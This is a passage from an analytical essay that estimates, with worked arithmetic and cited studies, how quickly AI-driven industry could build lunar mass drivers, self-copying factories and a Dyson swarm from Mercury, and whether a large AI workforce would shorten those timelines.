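The Moon suits this well because of its low escape speed (2.4 kilometers per second) and lack of air, and solar panels can power the coils. The length of the track depends on how much acceleration the load can bear:

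length = speed² / (2 × acceleration)

| Acceleration | Track length to reach lunar escape speed |
|---|---|
| 10,000 g | 29 meters |
| 1,800 g | 160 meters |
| 100 g | 2.9 kilometers |
| 10 g | 29 kilometers |

The physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed such a launcher in 1974 to throw baseball-sized lumps of ore into space. David writes in *Elon Musk wants to put a satellite catapult on the moon* that later prototypes indicated a track of 160 meters would be long enough. O'Neill and his colleague Henry Kolm thought a track of several kilometers could deliver 600,000 tons a year. Accelerating that much material would take about 53 megawatts if no energy were lost, which is less than many data centers use.

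Satellites are more delicate than ore. They would have to withstand the 10,000 g or more that Thubron warns of in *Elon Musk wants to launch AI satellites from the Moon* only if the track were very short. On a 29-kilometer track, a satellite would undergo 10 g, about twice what many rockets impose, but the track would need far more coils, all carefully aligned. A satellite also needs a small engine to stay in lunar orbit, because anything thrown from the surface below escape speed falls back.

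Robert Peterkin of General Atomics, which makes electromagnetic launchers, recommends developing the one that launches aircraft from the US Navy's carrier *Gerald R. Ford*. It reaches about 100 meters per second. Lunar escape speed is 24 times as high, and reaching it takes more than 500 times as much energy per kilogram.

### SpaceX's lunar factories

In February 2026, Elon Musk announced that SpaceX wanted to make AI satellites on the Moon and launch them with a mass driver. David reports that Musk wrote this could add 500 to 1,000 terawatts of satellites a year and "harness a non-trivial percentage of the sun's power". At SpaceX's target of 100 kilowatts per ton, 500 terawatts of satellites would weigh five billion tons. In the faster of the 1980 study's two cases, a seed factory would need about 37 years to grow to that output. Even at 1,000 terawatts a year, capturing 1 percent of the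 Sun's light would take nearly four billion years, so Musk's claim about the Sun's power makes sense only if production keeps doubling long after it reaches that rate.

On August 4, Musk told investors that robots would help build the factories, which would first make parts for SpaceX's planned million-satellite constellation, including solar panels and radiators. The company gave no detailed plan for the robots, according to The Indian Express' *SpaceX plans to build factories on the Moon, says Elon Musk*. Thubron notes that Musk's February plan also had no timeline or cost estimate. By November, SpaceX was also competing for $10 billion of NASA contracts to build a lunar base, according to Osmonbekov's *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (2026). NASA wants astronauts to stay at the base for long periods, so the program could pay for landers and power stations that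 a factory would also need.

Panels and radiators are a sensible start because they are large and simple, but making them on the Moon may not save any launches if the servers still come from Earth. By Forethought's figures, a satellite needs about 20 kilograms of panels and radiators for each kilowatt, plus 11 kilograms of servers. SpaceX could launch all 31 kilograms straight to low Earth orbit. Landing only the servers on the Moon would require launching about 66 kilograms to low Earth orbit, about twice as much. If the lunar factory also made the racks, wiring and cooling, it would need much less mass from Earth than launching whole satellites, because bare chips weigh less than a kilogram per kilowatt.

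### Robots in place of settlers

Most of the machines that both models depend on don't exist. Nobody has built a factory on Earth that copies itself from soil, although the 1980 team proposed doing this first. In the first test, a robot would assemble a second robot from supplied parts, and the second would then have to assemble a third. Later tests would replace the parts with metal bars and finally with raw minerals.

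Metzger and colleagues reply mainly to an older objection, the cost of people. In the 1980s, O'Neill estimated that a space colony would need more than 10,000 inhabitants to manufacture profitably. In the 1990s, the engineer Robert Zubrin argued that growing food for lunar workers would take too much energy, and that the Moon had too little hydrogen, nitrogen and carbon. Robots don't need food, and probes have since found all three elements in ice at the lunar poles. This answers those older estimates, but it doesn't make the missing machines easier to invent. Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that 3D printing has to improve before the last generations are possible, and their figures exclude the cost of developing the technology.

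The scenario endings supply much of what was missing in 2013. The model requires robots that learn from success and failure by the end of bootstrapping, projected for around 2030. In the scenarios, superhuman AI exists before the first machine lands. This AI could run the robots without a growing staff of operators on Earth and design better tools for them. Production would still have to wait for metal to cool and for the Sun to rise, and people or robots would have to test the new machines in lunar dust.

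Cheap launch may help even more. Metzger and colleagues started with crude machines because reaching low orbit cost about $10,000 per kilogram, so launching a 100-ton seed would have cost $4 billion. At $100 per kilogram, it would cost $40 million. A robot economy on Earth could therefore skip the crude generations and land complete factories, including chip plants. Suppose it landed a million tons of equipment with full closure, and the equipment tripled every year. If each ton also made about three tons of parts a year, as in Metzger's first set, the Moon's output would reach a trillion tons a year after 11 or 12 years, not counting the time needed for the 60,000 flights that deliver the first million tons.

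## Taking Mercury apart: the engineering case for a Dyson swarm

Mercury has four and a half times the Moon's mass, gets nearly seven times as much sunlight per square meter and has almost no air. That makes it an obvious source of material for a Dyson swarm, and *AI 2027* mentions it as one place its AI might mine. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) contains the best-known calculation of how long it would take to dismantle the planet. Armstrong and Sandberg, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to show that a civilization could send probes to every galaxy within reach, which makes the absence of visible aliens more puzzling. Launching the probes would take about six hours of the Sun's output, so they needed a way to collect that energy.

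Epoch AI calls Armstrong and Sandberg's paper a striking example of exploratory engineering, the study of machines that known physics allows but nobody can build yet. They assume that people can eventually automate any task they can perform, and they expect AI and self-copying machines within the next few millennia. They therefore count years from the day the first panels start working on Mercury and give no calendar date.

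### From one square kilometer to a whole planet

The plan is a loop with four steps.

1. Machines lay out one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury.
2. A third of the sunlight becomes usable power. A tenth of that power throws material into space, for instance with mass drivers, and the rest goes into digging, refining and losses.
3. Half of the material is suitable for solar collectors. Making the collectors and moving them into the right orbits takes five years.
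4. The collectors beam their power back to Mercury, where it lifts more material.

The first square kilometer yields about 3 gigawatts, of which 0.3 gigawatts go into lifting material. At 9 megajoules per kilogram, that lifts 34 kilograms a second, or roughly a million tons a year. (This and later figures in this section are my own arithmetic unless a source is named.) Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors weigh 3.92 kilograms per square meter, so each year of launches supplies 135 square kilometers of collectors. The first ones start working in year five, and the total area reaches about 680 square kilometers by year ten and about 230,000 by year fifteen.

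In the paper, this process takes Mercury apart completely in 31 years and 85 days. Nearly all the material leaves in the last four of those years. The final collectors then need another five years to reach their positions, so the swarm is complete after about 36 years.

Recalculating from the listed assumptions gives 35 years to take Mercury apart, four more than the paper gives. The original calculation may have left out the assumed loss of half the lifted material, because the gap nearly closes if all of it becomes collectors. The difference hardly matters for a model this rough. The next table starts from 35 years and changes one assumption at a time.

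| Assumption | Twice as favorable | Half as favorable |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the first array | 34 years | 36 years |
| Efficiency of the collectors | 31 years | 40 years |
| Delay before material becomes working collectors | 20 years | 62 years |

Energy is so plentiful near the Sun that the delay matters most. In under three days, a working collector gathers enough energy to dig up, refine and launch its replacement, which then takes five years to arrive. Mercury would be gone in ten years if the delay were one year, and in less than two if it were one month.

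The swarm doubles about every eight months, because each collector supplies the energy for many others during the five-year wait. People sometimes mistake the five years for the doubling time, but at that rate the 55 doublings from one square kilometer to a full swarm would take 276 years.

Armstrong and Sandberg say that the details are not very important as long as the loop works. That is true of the first array and the efficiency, but much less true of the delay. The delay covers factories that nobody has designed in detail, and Armstrong and Sandberg's only argument for it is that it is far longer than Mercury's 88-day orbit.

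The model also leaves out the growth of the mines and mass drivers. In the last year, machines would have to lift about three quarters of the planet. If each ton of equipment could handle a thousand tons of rock a year, the equipment would weigh 250,000 trillion tons. That is less than a tenth of a percent of Mercury's mass, so there is plenty of material. But launchers and refineries are harder to make than sheets of metal, and they would have to multiply as fast as the collectors. The closure problem from the lunar studies applies here too, since every refinery needs motors and chips.

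### A trillion tons is a few millimeters of Mercury

Taking Mercury apart means lifting every kilogram out of the gravity of what remains. Armstrong and Sandberg put the total energy at 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, about what the Sun gives off in an hour and twenty minutes. That averages 5.5 megajoules per kilogram, starting at 9 and falling almost to zero as the remaining mass shrinks.

The race ending of *AI 2027* needs far less. For the one trillion tons used to test it earlier:

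10¹⁵ kg × 9 MJ/kg = 9 × 10²¹ joules

9 × 10²¹ J / 5 years ≈ 57 terawatts

This is about three times the 18.35 terawatts that *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) gives for the world's power use in 2019. With Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiencies, the panels to supply it would cover about 190,000 square kilometers if they always faced the Sun. Panels lying flat on the ground, through nights that last 88 Earth days, would need four times that area, or 1 percent of Mercury's surface. An AI could therefore get its trillion tons without beaming power back from orbit. A trillion tons of crust would form a layer less than half a centimeter thick if it were spread evenly over the planet.

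A swarm of that mass is also tiny compared with the Sun. Suppose the collectors weigh one kilogram per square meter and orbit at the Earth's distance:

10¹⁵ m² × 1,361 W/m² ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ watts

The swarm would catch about eight times as much sunlight as the Earth, which intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. The swarm's share would be less than four billionths of the Sun's output. At Mercury's distance, the same collectors would catch nearly seven times as much, or about 24 billionths. Even at Earth's distance and one-third efficiency, the swarm would supply about 25,000 times humanity's 2019 rate of energy use.

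"Rings of satellites" fairly describes such a structure, but "Dyson swarm" overstates it if the term implies capturing a sizeable share of the Sun's light. Going from a trillion tons to all of Mercury takes another 28 doublings.

With the five-year delay, the loop would lift its first trillion tons after about 16 years and turn the usable part into collectors by year 21. If the loop started in 2030, having the material in place five years later would require a delay of about one year and a first array covering ten square kilometers. That pace is fast but doesn't look physically impossible. Having the array on Mercury in 2030 may be harder.

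### Doubling every month

One estimate from an online forum is much shorter than the paper's, at about four years to dismantle Mercury. It assumes a colony that starts at a million tons and doubles every month.

log₂(3.3 × 10²³ kg / 10⁹ kg) ≈ 48 doublings, or 48 months

The arithmetic is right and matches Armstrong and Sandberg's own model, in which a monthly doubling corresponds to a delay of about four months and gives 4.4 years from a single square kilometer of panels. Refining the material, building the collectors and moving them into position must all fit within those four months, little more than one of Mercury's orbits.

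Some evidence points toward such speeds. According to Epoch AI, Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labor could build, and found that it could double within weeks. But panels are the easiest part of the loop to copy. Doubling every month would require everything else, including the chips, to keep pace, and no published design comes close.

The estimate also leaves out waste heat. With monthly doublings, machines would lift the last half of Mercury in one month, using about 2 × 10²³ watts for lifting alone. If an additional tenth of that power were released as heat in the ground, the surface would reach more than 8,000 kelvins, well above the temperature of the Sun's surface and hot enough to destroy both the ground and the machines mining it.

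### How much heat the surface can lose

The undated essay *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* works through this objection. Mercury has no air or water to carry heat away, so its surface has to radiate it, and the Stefan-Boltzmann law, which sets the size of a satellite's radiators, applies to the whole planet. A surface at 1,000 kelvins radiates about 56,700 watts per square meter:

56,700 W/m² × 7.5 × 10¹³ m² ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁸ watts

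Suppose that waste heat equals a tenth of the lifting energy, which means very good launchers and no other losses on the ground. The surface would then have to shed 1.8 × 10²⁹ joules:

1.8 × 10²⁹ J / 4.2 × 10¹⁸ W ≈ 1,350 years

This estimate still treats the surface area as constant. The planet's surface shrinks as it loses material, which raises the time to about 2,200 years. The table leaves out the shrinking and shows how much the time depends on temperature and waste.

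| Surface temperature | Heat equal to a tenth of the lifting energy | Heat equal to all of the lifting energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 1,350 years | 13,500 years |
| 2,000 K | 84 years | 840 years |
| 3,000 K | 17 years | 166 years |
| 4,000 K | 5 years | 53 years |

The essay assumes a launcher that wastes half its power, as in the last column. It notes that most of Mercury's materials melt at around 2,000 kelvins and boil by about 3,000, and that the most heat-resistant solid it identifies, tantalum hafnium carbide, melts at about 4,000. Even 1,000 kelvins is too hot for ordinary electronics and for the superconducting coils that would make a mass driver efficient, so the machines would need their own cooling.

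*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* also calculates that Mercury would reach 97,000 kelvins if it absorbed and radiated the Sun's entire output. That overstates the heating in the 2013 paper's plan. Because of the five-year delay, most of the swarm is still under construction when the last of the planet is removed, and working collectors catch only about half a percent of the sunlight. But only a tenth of the power that reaches Mercury goes into lifting material. If the rest all became heat at the surface, the surface would still reach about 18,500 kelvins in the final weeks. Armstrong and Sandberg worry about how to cool the planet's core during the work but don't calculate a limit for the surface.

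Another common online objection to the paper is that sunlight can't make an object hotter than the Sun. This is true of mirrors and lenses. Surrounding Mercury with perfect mirrors could deliver at most about 5 × 10²¹ watts, a hundredth of what the loop uses by its end. But the collectors can turn sunlight into electricity and beam it as microwaves, losing part of the energy as heat in space. A laboratory can use solar panels to run a furnace hotter than the Sun for the same reason, so thermodynamics doesn't forbid the plan, although the machines receiving the power would still melt.

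None of this affects the race ending. If nine tenths of the beamed power heats the ground and the surface stays at 1,000 kelvins, the heat limit stops growth about 23 years into the recalculated model. By then the machines have lifted about 1,700 trillion tons, and they could keep lifting nearly that much every year. With the same share of waste, lifting one trillion tons in five years would add about 7 watts of heat per square meter of surface, compared with the thousands the Sun already delivers at noon.

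### Ways around the heat

The easiest way to speed up dismantling the whole planet is to waste less energy on the ground. Refining can move into orbit, where each factory has its own radiators. If launchers then wasted 1 percent of the lifting energy, the 1,350 years at 1,000 kelvins would shrink to 135. Electromagnetic launchers might in principle be that efficient. Armstrong and Sandberg cite theoretical efficiencies close to 100 percent for superconducting coilguns, but they assume only 50 percent for the launchers that send off their probes.

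The departing rock can also carry heat away, since machines could use the ore as coolant before launching it and let it cool in space. A tenth of the lifting energy is about half a megajoule per kilogram, enough to warm rock by 500 to 1,000 degrees. Using the ore as coolant seems the strongest reply, although it works less well deep inside the planet, where the material is already hot. Pumping heat into the ground works badly because, as *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* notes, heat would move only tens of meters through silicate rock in a decade.

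Raised radiators are a larger undertaking. The essay suggests orbital rings, which are bands of fast-moving material around a planet that magnetically hold up stationary platforms. These platforms could carry heat exchangers. If the work took 31 years at a steady pace, with a tenth of the energy lost as heat and radiators at 1,000 kelvins, the system would need a radiator area about 43 times Mercury's surface area. Stacking panels close together doesn't help, because panels that face each other only exchange heat. The outer edge would instead have to be about 16,000 kilometers from the planet's center, more than six times Mercury's radius.

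Asteroids avoid the difficulty because small bodies have more surface area relative to the energy needed to dismantle them. That energy grows with the fifth power of the radius, while surface area grows with the square. Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt, could shed the heat from its dismantling in about a year and a half under the assumptions that gave 1,350 years for Mercury. The essay gives the belt's total mass as 2.39 × 10²¹ kilograms, which is about 1/140 of Mercury's mass but 2.4 million times the trillion tons in the race ending.

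But sunlight at Ceres is about 50 times weaker than at Mercury. If the collectors stayed at Ceres, Armstrong and Sandberg's loop would double every 21 months instead of every eight. An AI might therefore start at Mercury and turn to the asteroids once heat slows it down, as the essay proposes.

Most plans could also stop before dismantling the whole planet. Removing the outermost 1 percent of Mercury takes about 1.7 percent of the energy needed to dismantle all of it. If a tenth of that energy became waste heat, a surface at 1,000 kelvins could radiate it away in 22 years. With collectors weighing 3.92 kilograms per square meter, the material would make a swarm that catches about 1 percent of the Sun's light. If the collectors were a hundred times lighter, the same material would be enough to catch all of it.

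Collectors this thin are conceivable. Armstrong and Sandberg got their figure of 3.92 kilograms per square meter by spreading half of Mercury's mass over a sphere the size of its orbit, and they expect the actual structure to be a film about a thousandth of a millimeter thick on stiffer struts. At the extreme, a reflecting foil of about 1.5 grams per square meter could hover without orbiting, held up by the pressure of sunlight. Surrounding the Sun with this foil at Mercury's distance would take about 7 percent of the mass of Ceres. The foil would need additional equipment to turn the light into power, and nobody has made it in anything like this quantity. Still, the mass of a Dyson swarm depends far more on its design than on how much sunlight it catches.

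### Eight years to reach Mercury

A rocket must first deliver the seed to Mercury. The European and Japanese mission BepiColombo, which carries two scientific orbiters, left Earth in October 2018 and entered orbit around Mercury on November 21, 2026. On the way, it flew past Earth once, Venus twice and Mercury six times, according to ESA's *Marking one year until BepiColombo reaches Mercury*.

A spacecraft leaving the Earth starts with the Earth's speed around the Sun. It has to lose energy to fall inward, but the Sun's gravity then speeds it up so much that it flies past Mercury unless something slows it. An operations editor at the European Space Agency (ESA), quoted in Infobae's *Una sonda espacial logró entrar en la órbita de Mercurio* (2026), said that the difficulty is losing enough energy to follow Mercury's path, and that Mercury is technically harder to reach than Pluto. BepiColombo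 lost that energy using solar-electric engines and flybys. After its last flyby of Mercury, it moved around the Sun at nearly Mercury's speed, according to *1 Earth, 2 Venus, 6 Mercury*, a page by Japan's space agency (JAXA).

The mission also shows how easily such a trip can be delayed. A solar panel problem in April 2024 reduced the power available to the electric engines, and the weaker thrust moved the arrival from December 2025 to November 2026, according to *A new mission starting today* (2026). During the final burn, a software glitch stopped the thrusters early, leaving the spacecraft in a 75-hour orbit instead of the planned 58-hour one. ESA's *Latest updates* (2026) reports that this requires no extra burns and won't prevent the orbiters from doing their work.

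A rocket with enough propellant could go much faster. The simplest direct path, half an ellipse that touches both planets' orbits, takes about three and a half months. Earth and Mercury line up for it every 116 days, compared with 26 months for Mars, so a factory on Mercury could get spare parts from Earth three times a year. An industry that doubles every eight months would grow by less than half between deliveries.

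The fast route is very expensive in propellant. From low Earth orbit, a lander needs about 5.5 kilometers per second to set off and 10.5 to stop on Mercury's surface, where there is no air to brake in. For the methane rocket used in earlier examples:

e^(16 / 3.4) ≈ 110

Landing one ton on Mercury therefore takes about 110 tons in low Earth orbit, compared with six for the Moon. That ton includes the lander's own tanks and engines.

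The seed in the 2013 paper is light enough to make this conceivable. A square kilometer of its collectors weighs 3,900 tons, and machinery to handle a million tons of rock a year might add another 1,000 tons. Landing 5,000 tons would require putting 550,000 tons into low orbit. At 150 tons per flight, that is about 3,700 Starship flights, which would take roughly half a year at the launch rate SpaceX is aiming for. The million-ton colony in the forum estimate would take 730,000 flights.

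Electric engines need much less propellant, but a journey like BepiColombo's takes longer than the five years the race ending allows for the whole project. An AI could instead send the equipment from the Moon or use nuclear engines, but the lunar facilities or the engines would first take time to build. Radio signals take 5 to 12 minutes each way between Earth and Mercury, so the machines would have to work without real-time control from Earth.

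### Other designs, and what happens to a swarm without repairs

*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* proposes building 5.5 billion satellites in factories on the surface of Mars and launching them into orbit around the planet with electromagnetic accelerators. Construction could start by 2040, and the swarm could match the world's 2019 power use within fifty years. Armstrong and Sandberg's loop would pass that level in about eleven years. Location explains part of the difference, because sunlight is about 15 times weaker at Mars than at Mercury and lifting a kilogram off Mars takes 40 percent more energy.

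The Mars design is small by Dyson's standard. Its abstract gives an efficiency of 0.74 to 2.77 percent of the Sun's output. These figures make sense if they are the percentage of the sunlight hitting the satellites that reaches users as power. Each satellite would then have an area of a few hundred square meters. The figures can't be the share of the Sun's total output that the satellites catch, because even 0.74 percent of that is over a hundred billion times the world's power use.

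A full swarm would also be crowded, so collectors could collide or shade one another. Armstrong and Sandberg consider this manageable because suitable orbits exist and the collectors have ample energy for corrections. If the corrections stop, collectors drift onto crossing orbits and fragments from each collision hit others, according to a paper by the astronomer Brian Lacki. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) discusses the paper as a guide to finding the ruins of alien civilizations.

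According to a summary of Lacki's results on the website Project Dyson (2026), collisions would destroy most unmaintained swarms within a few million years. Sorting the collectors into rings at different distances from the star lengthens the time between collisions within each ring to tens of thousands of years. A swarm around a red dwarf, a dim star with about a tenth of the Sun's radius, breaks up in about four months. Collisions in a trillion-ton swarm around the Sun would be far rarer than in any of these cases, because its collectors would cover only a few billionths of the sky as seen from the Sun.

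## Whether a large AI workforce would shorten these timelines

The estimates so far come from today's industry or from designs by human engineers. Defenders of the scenario endings can reply that superhuman AI would shorten all of them because the world would have far more and far better engineers.

### The argument from labor

The argument rests on two claims that Epoch AI separated. The first is that automated AI research will soon produce vast numbers of AI workers better than the best people. The second is that a shortage of skilled workers is the main limit on new technology, so enough of them would bring about space industry within a few years.

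The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra makes the boldest case that a large AI workforce would shorten these timelines. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, she expects a population of superhuman AIs to "likely develop truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" after a year or two. In a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, she saw a "pretty good chance" of about 10,000 years' worth of progress by 2050. The later date is compatible with the first forecast if the AI workforce takes some years to arrive.

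Some numbers support the first premise. *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, an essay summarizing Forethought's report *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that the number of AI models companies can run grows 25-fold a year. That is 500 times as fast as the number of human researchers grows, and means a doubling every 2.6 months (own arithmetic here and in the rest of this section, unless a source is named). More copies are not necessarily more capable, but Epoch AI considers this half of the argument quite plausible.

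The second premise matters more for the space timelines. *The future will be weirder than that* supposes that another 500 years of progress would give people self-replicating probes and nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom). AI working 100 times as fast could then develop both in about five years, but only if everything people would do in those 500 years can go 100 times as fast.

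### Denain and Ho's objection

In their Epoch AI essay, Denain and Ho point out that a nuclear weapon is harder to make than an axe, whoever makes it. When a technology arrives therefore depends on how difficult it is as well as on who is working on it, and few people have studied the difficulty. Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* similarly estimates that explosive growth in physical industry gets about 1 percent as much attention as explosive growth in AI capabilities.

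Their three-step method is to define one technology, fix assumptions about the AI, and estimate the time or resources needed. The definition and assumptions must be precise. Their example of a concrete definition is a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local material and launches the copies at a large fraction of the speed of light. The assumptions might cover how many AI workers there are, how fast they think, how much computing each one needs and what machines they can control.

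Cotra's spacecraft shows why the definition matters. At 90 percent of the speed of light, a one-gram probe has about 32 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly what it takes to make the propellant for two Starship launches. A one-ton probe has a million times as much, or about ten weeks of the world's energy use. Superhuman engineers might launch the one-gram probe with existing power stations, but the one-ton probe needs a much larger energy industry, however good its design.

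Denain and Ho argue that considering what a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build gives a useful lower bound on what superintelligent AIs could do, even if nobody can predict exactly what they will do. If the expert-level AIs could build something within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, the disagreement narrows to which extra abilities would make the difference.

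They also defend such calculations by citing past successes. Arthur C. Clarke, for example, worked out how three satellites could relay signals around the world about 19 years before it happened. They admit that they chose successful examples, and nobody has counted the failures. Clarke's calculation also showed that a relay network was possible, which is easier than predicting when someone would build it.

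### The method applied to a lunar factory

The 1980 NASA team's goal was a 100-ton factory that makes a complete copy of itself from lunar soil in a year. For a full test, this example requires the copy to include its own chips and bearings. It also assumes a million AIs, each as good as a top engineer, thinking ten times as fast and never resting, with plenty of robots, workshops and rockets.

The AIs would need little time to design the factory. At 1,000 hours of engineering for each of its roughly one million parts, the design would take a billion hours, and the AIs work 240 million hours a day. They would finish in a little over four days if the work divided perfectly, or in about six weeks if poor coordination wasted nine tenths of their effort.

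Testing takes much longer. The engineers have to build trial versions, see what fails and build again. Then the factory has to make a copy, and that copy has to make another, since a copy that can't reproduce would end the growth:

time = rounds of testing × length of a round + 2 × copying time

This gives two years with four rounds of three months and a copying time of six months, and seven years with ten rounds of six months and a copying time of one year. Neither figure includes delivery to the Moon, and nobody has the data to choose between them.

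| Input | Figures available | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the seed | 100 tons (1980); 7.7 tons for a first set that can't copy itself (2013) | A full list of parts |
| Closure | 90 to 96 percent for particular products | The smallest set of machines that can also make chips and bearings |
| Copying time | One year, chosen as a goal in 1980 | Measured speeds for the whole chain from soil to finished machine |
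| Rounds of testing | None for a self-copying factory | How many designs fail before one works |
| Working life | Two weeks for the instruments on Blue Ghost | Years of wear in dust, vacuum and cold |

Most of these gaps can only be filled by measurements, so adding designers would help little. The AIs could get many of the measurements quickly by building hundreds of trial factories on Earth at once, which no human program could afford. That would reduce the number of rounds of testing, but each round would still take as long as the machines need to run.

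### What more thinking can shorten

Computer scientists have a formula for this problem, Amdahl's law. If a share s of a job has to run at its normal pace and AI does the rest n times as fast, then:

new time = old time × (s + (1 − s) / n)

The table applies it to the 500 years of progress from the earlier example.

| Share that can't go faster | AI works 100 times as fast | AI works infinitely fast |
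|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | No time |
| 1 percent | 10 years | 5 years |
| 5 percent | 30 years | 25 years |
| 10 percent | 55 years | 50 years |

If even 5 percent of the work can't go faster, the five years become thirty. That estimate probably overstates the delay, because people ran many past experiments one after another only because they lacked money or staff. The share that matters is the longest chain of steps that each depend on the previous step's result.

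A large AI workforce would shorten design, simulation and planning the most, and a government can abolish the wait for permits. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Damon Binder assumes that AI eliminates regulatory delays entirely and that construction matches the fastest known examples. He keeps the minimum times he calls physics floors, such as the time for concrete to harden, for furnace linings to cure and for a new chip factory to reach a good yield.

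Flight tests fall in between. Starship's recent flights came about two months apart, and a robot workforce with spare rockets might cut that to a week. Ten successive corrections would then take ten weeks instead of twenty months. A corrected part can reach the Moon in three days, but one bound for Mercury has to wait for the planets to line up, which happens every 116 days on the fast route. Ten successive corrections there would take more than three years unless local factories could make the parts.

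Endurance tests are the hardest to speed up. Running a thousand bearings for a week reveals as many random breakdowns as running one bearing for 19 years, but it doesn't reveal wear that starts after a month. Engineers can make parts wear faster by adding heat or load, but only if they know how each affects the damage, and nobody knows this well yet for machines in lunar dust.

The data center that Elon Musk's xAI set up in Memphis in 2024 is a real case that supports the faster construction in *AI 2027*. By Jensen Huang's account, such a project normally takes three years of planning and one of installation, and xAI did it in 122 days. That is about twelve times as fast, but most of the usual four years is planning, the part that good organization can shorten most. xAI also moved into an empty appliance factory, which builders on the Moon could not do, and used mobile gas turbines before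 it had enough power from the grid.

Tesla's Shanghai car plant is a better guide to building from the ground up. According to Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, it went up in 168 days, two to four times faster than the one to two years most factories take. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could build large structures in three to six months.

Delays also limit growth after the first factory works. Binder gives the relation for a simple economy that reinvests everything:

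g = a × e^(−g × τ)

Here g is the growth rate, a is the amount of new equipment each ton of equipment makes in a year, and τ is the delay before new equipment starts working. The table gives the resulting doubling times.

| New equipment per ton per year | Delay of one year | Delay of one month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 tons | 7.9 months | 3.4 months |
| 30 tons | 3.3 months | 22 days |
| 300 tons | 2 months | 9 days |

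With a one-year delay, machines that are a hundred times as productive make growth only four times as fast. Cutting the delay to a month helps about as much as making the machines ten times as productive. Better engineers can do both, which is a good reason to expect a large AI workforce to shorten the timelines, as long as the delay comes from slow methods rather than travel or curing times.

### How fast an automated economy could grow

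Part 1 of Binder's series shows how each cost changes his estimate of roughly one doubling a year. The first column below assumes that plants run day and night with normal maintenance, and the second assumes no downtime. Each row adds another cost to those above it.

| Costs included | Doubling time, normal maintenance | Doubling time, no downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 9.8 months | 6.0 months |
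| Robots and computers replace workers | 10.5 months | 6.6 months |
| Poorer ores and a switch from fossil fuels | 11.9 months | 6.9 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

The first two rows bear on the second premise. Labor limits growth today because a new factory is useless without workers. Once robots can do the work, making their labor free shortens the doubling time by less than a month. Growth then depends on how quickly factories and machines can make more factories and machines.

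Binder also answers the worry that AI might fail at a few tasks. He argues in AI Frontiers that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, since people from all the other tasks could switch over. This argument applies to labor shortages but not to a two-year endurance test, which extra workers can't shorten.

A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* had expected advanced chips to be the main obstacle to yearly doubling, but on balance thought they probably wouldn't prevent rapid growth. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on a discussion forum made the more general criticism that Binder shows such growth is possible but says very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, since Part 1 calculates a maximum rate.

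*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* describes the solar power system that Binder found could double within weeks. Its panels are plastic films that weigh about 100 grams per square meter and last one year. Robots roll them out over the ground and staple them down. With batteries and 1,000 kilometers of power lines included, the system takes about ten days to generate the energy needed to make it. Once Binder counts the factories and construction delays, it could double every 16 days, and his other versions range from 9 to 23 days. Slow transport between the steps can lengthen the doubling time to about a month.

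That limit applies only to energy. With existing technology, free energy would raise Binder's maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, shortening the doubling time from 7.2 months to 5.5. Machine tools and steel would then be the bottleneck, and he thinks vehicles, robots and chips might hold back an advanced economy more than energy does.

Binder doesn't estimate growth in space, and his solar design couldn't easily be adapted for the Moon. Its plastic layers and carbon contact contain about 60 grams of carbon per square meter. To get that much carbon from ordinary lunar soil, a factory would have to process more than 600 kilograms of soil for each square meter of panel. The batteries take oxygen from the air and only have to last one night on Earth, while a lunar night lasts two weeks. A lunar panel could use glass and wouldn't need protection from rain and wind, but someone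 would have to recalculate the doubling time.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe growth in three stages. First, AI directs human workers through phones and sensors, which they think might raise physical output about tenfold. They estimate this by multiplying rough gains of twofold from better workers, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers moving to manual jobs. Next, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Finally, very small machines build almost anything physics allows.

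They estimate the second stage in two ways. American factories produce about half the value of their buildings and equipment each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years, or about one year with better management. A humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year pays for itself in five months, but new factories and rushed construction bring this closer to a year. They give an estimate of about a year in the main text, but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. For comparison, the world's stock of robots last took six years to double.

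They then expect growth to speed up as robots get cheaper. Experience in other industries suggests to them that the growth rate will double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it takes three, and the first doublings take a year each, the total time is:

3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 6 years

The total never passes six years, however many doublings follow. That limit would be two years with one doubling per step, and ten years with five. This is the best published support for the five years in the race ending of *AI 2027*, and it is stronger support than a constant one-year doubling time.

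The extrapolation also goes far beyond the data. Davidson and Hadshar extend it over a billionfold increase in robots, and their most aggressive case gives a doubling time of less than a second, which no physical factory could achieve. They turn to biology for a limit instead, noting that fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* reasonably asks why evolution should have found the fastest possible replicator, but Binder's evidence suggests that some improvements will run out early. The best iron and aluminum plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry requires, and decades of engineering have barely changed this.

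Davidson and Hadshar mention space only in a footnote. They write that growth has to slow once matter and energy run short, until people can expand beyond the Earth, but they don't estimate how long that expansion would take.

### What forecasters expect

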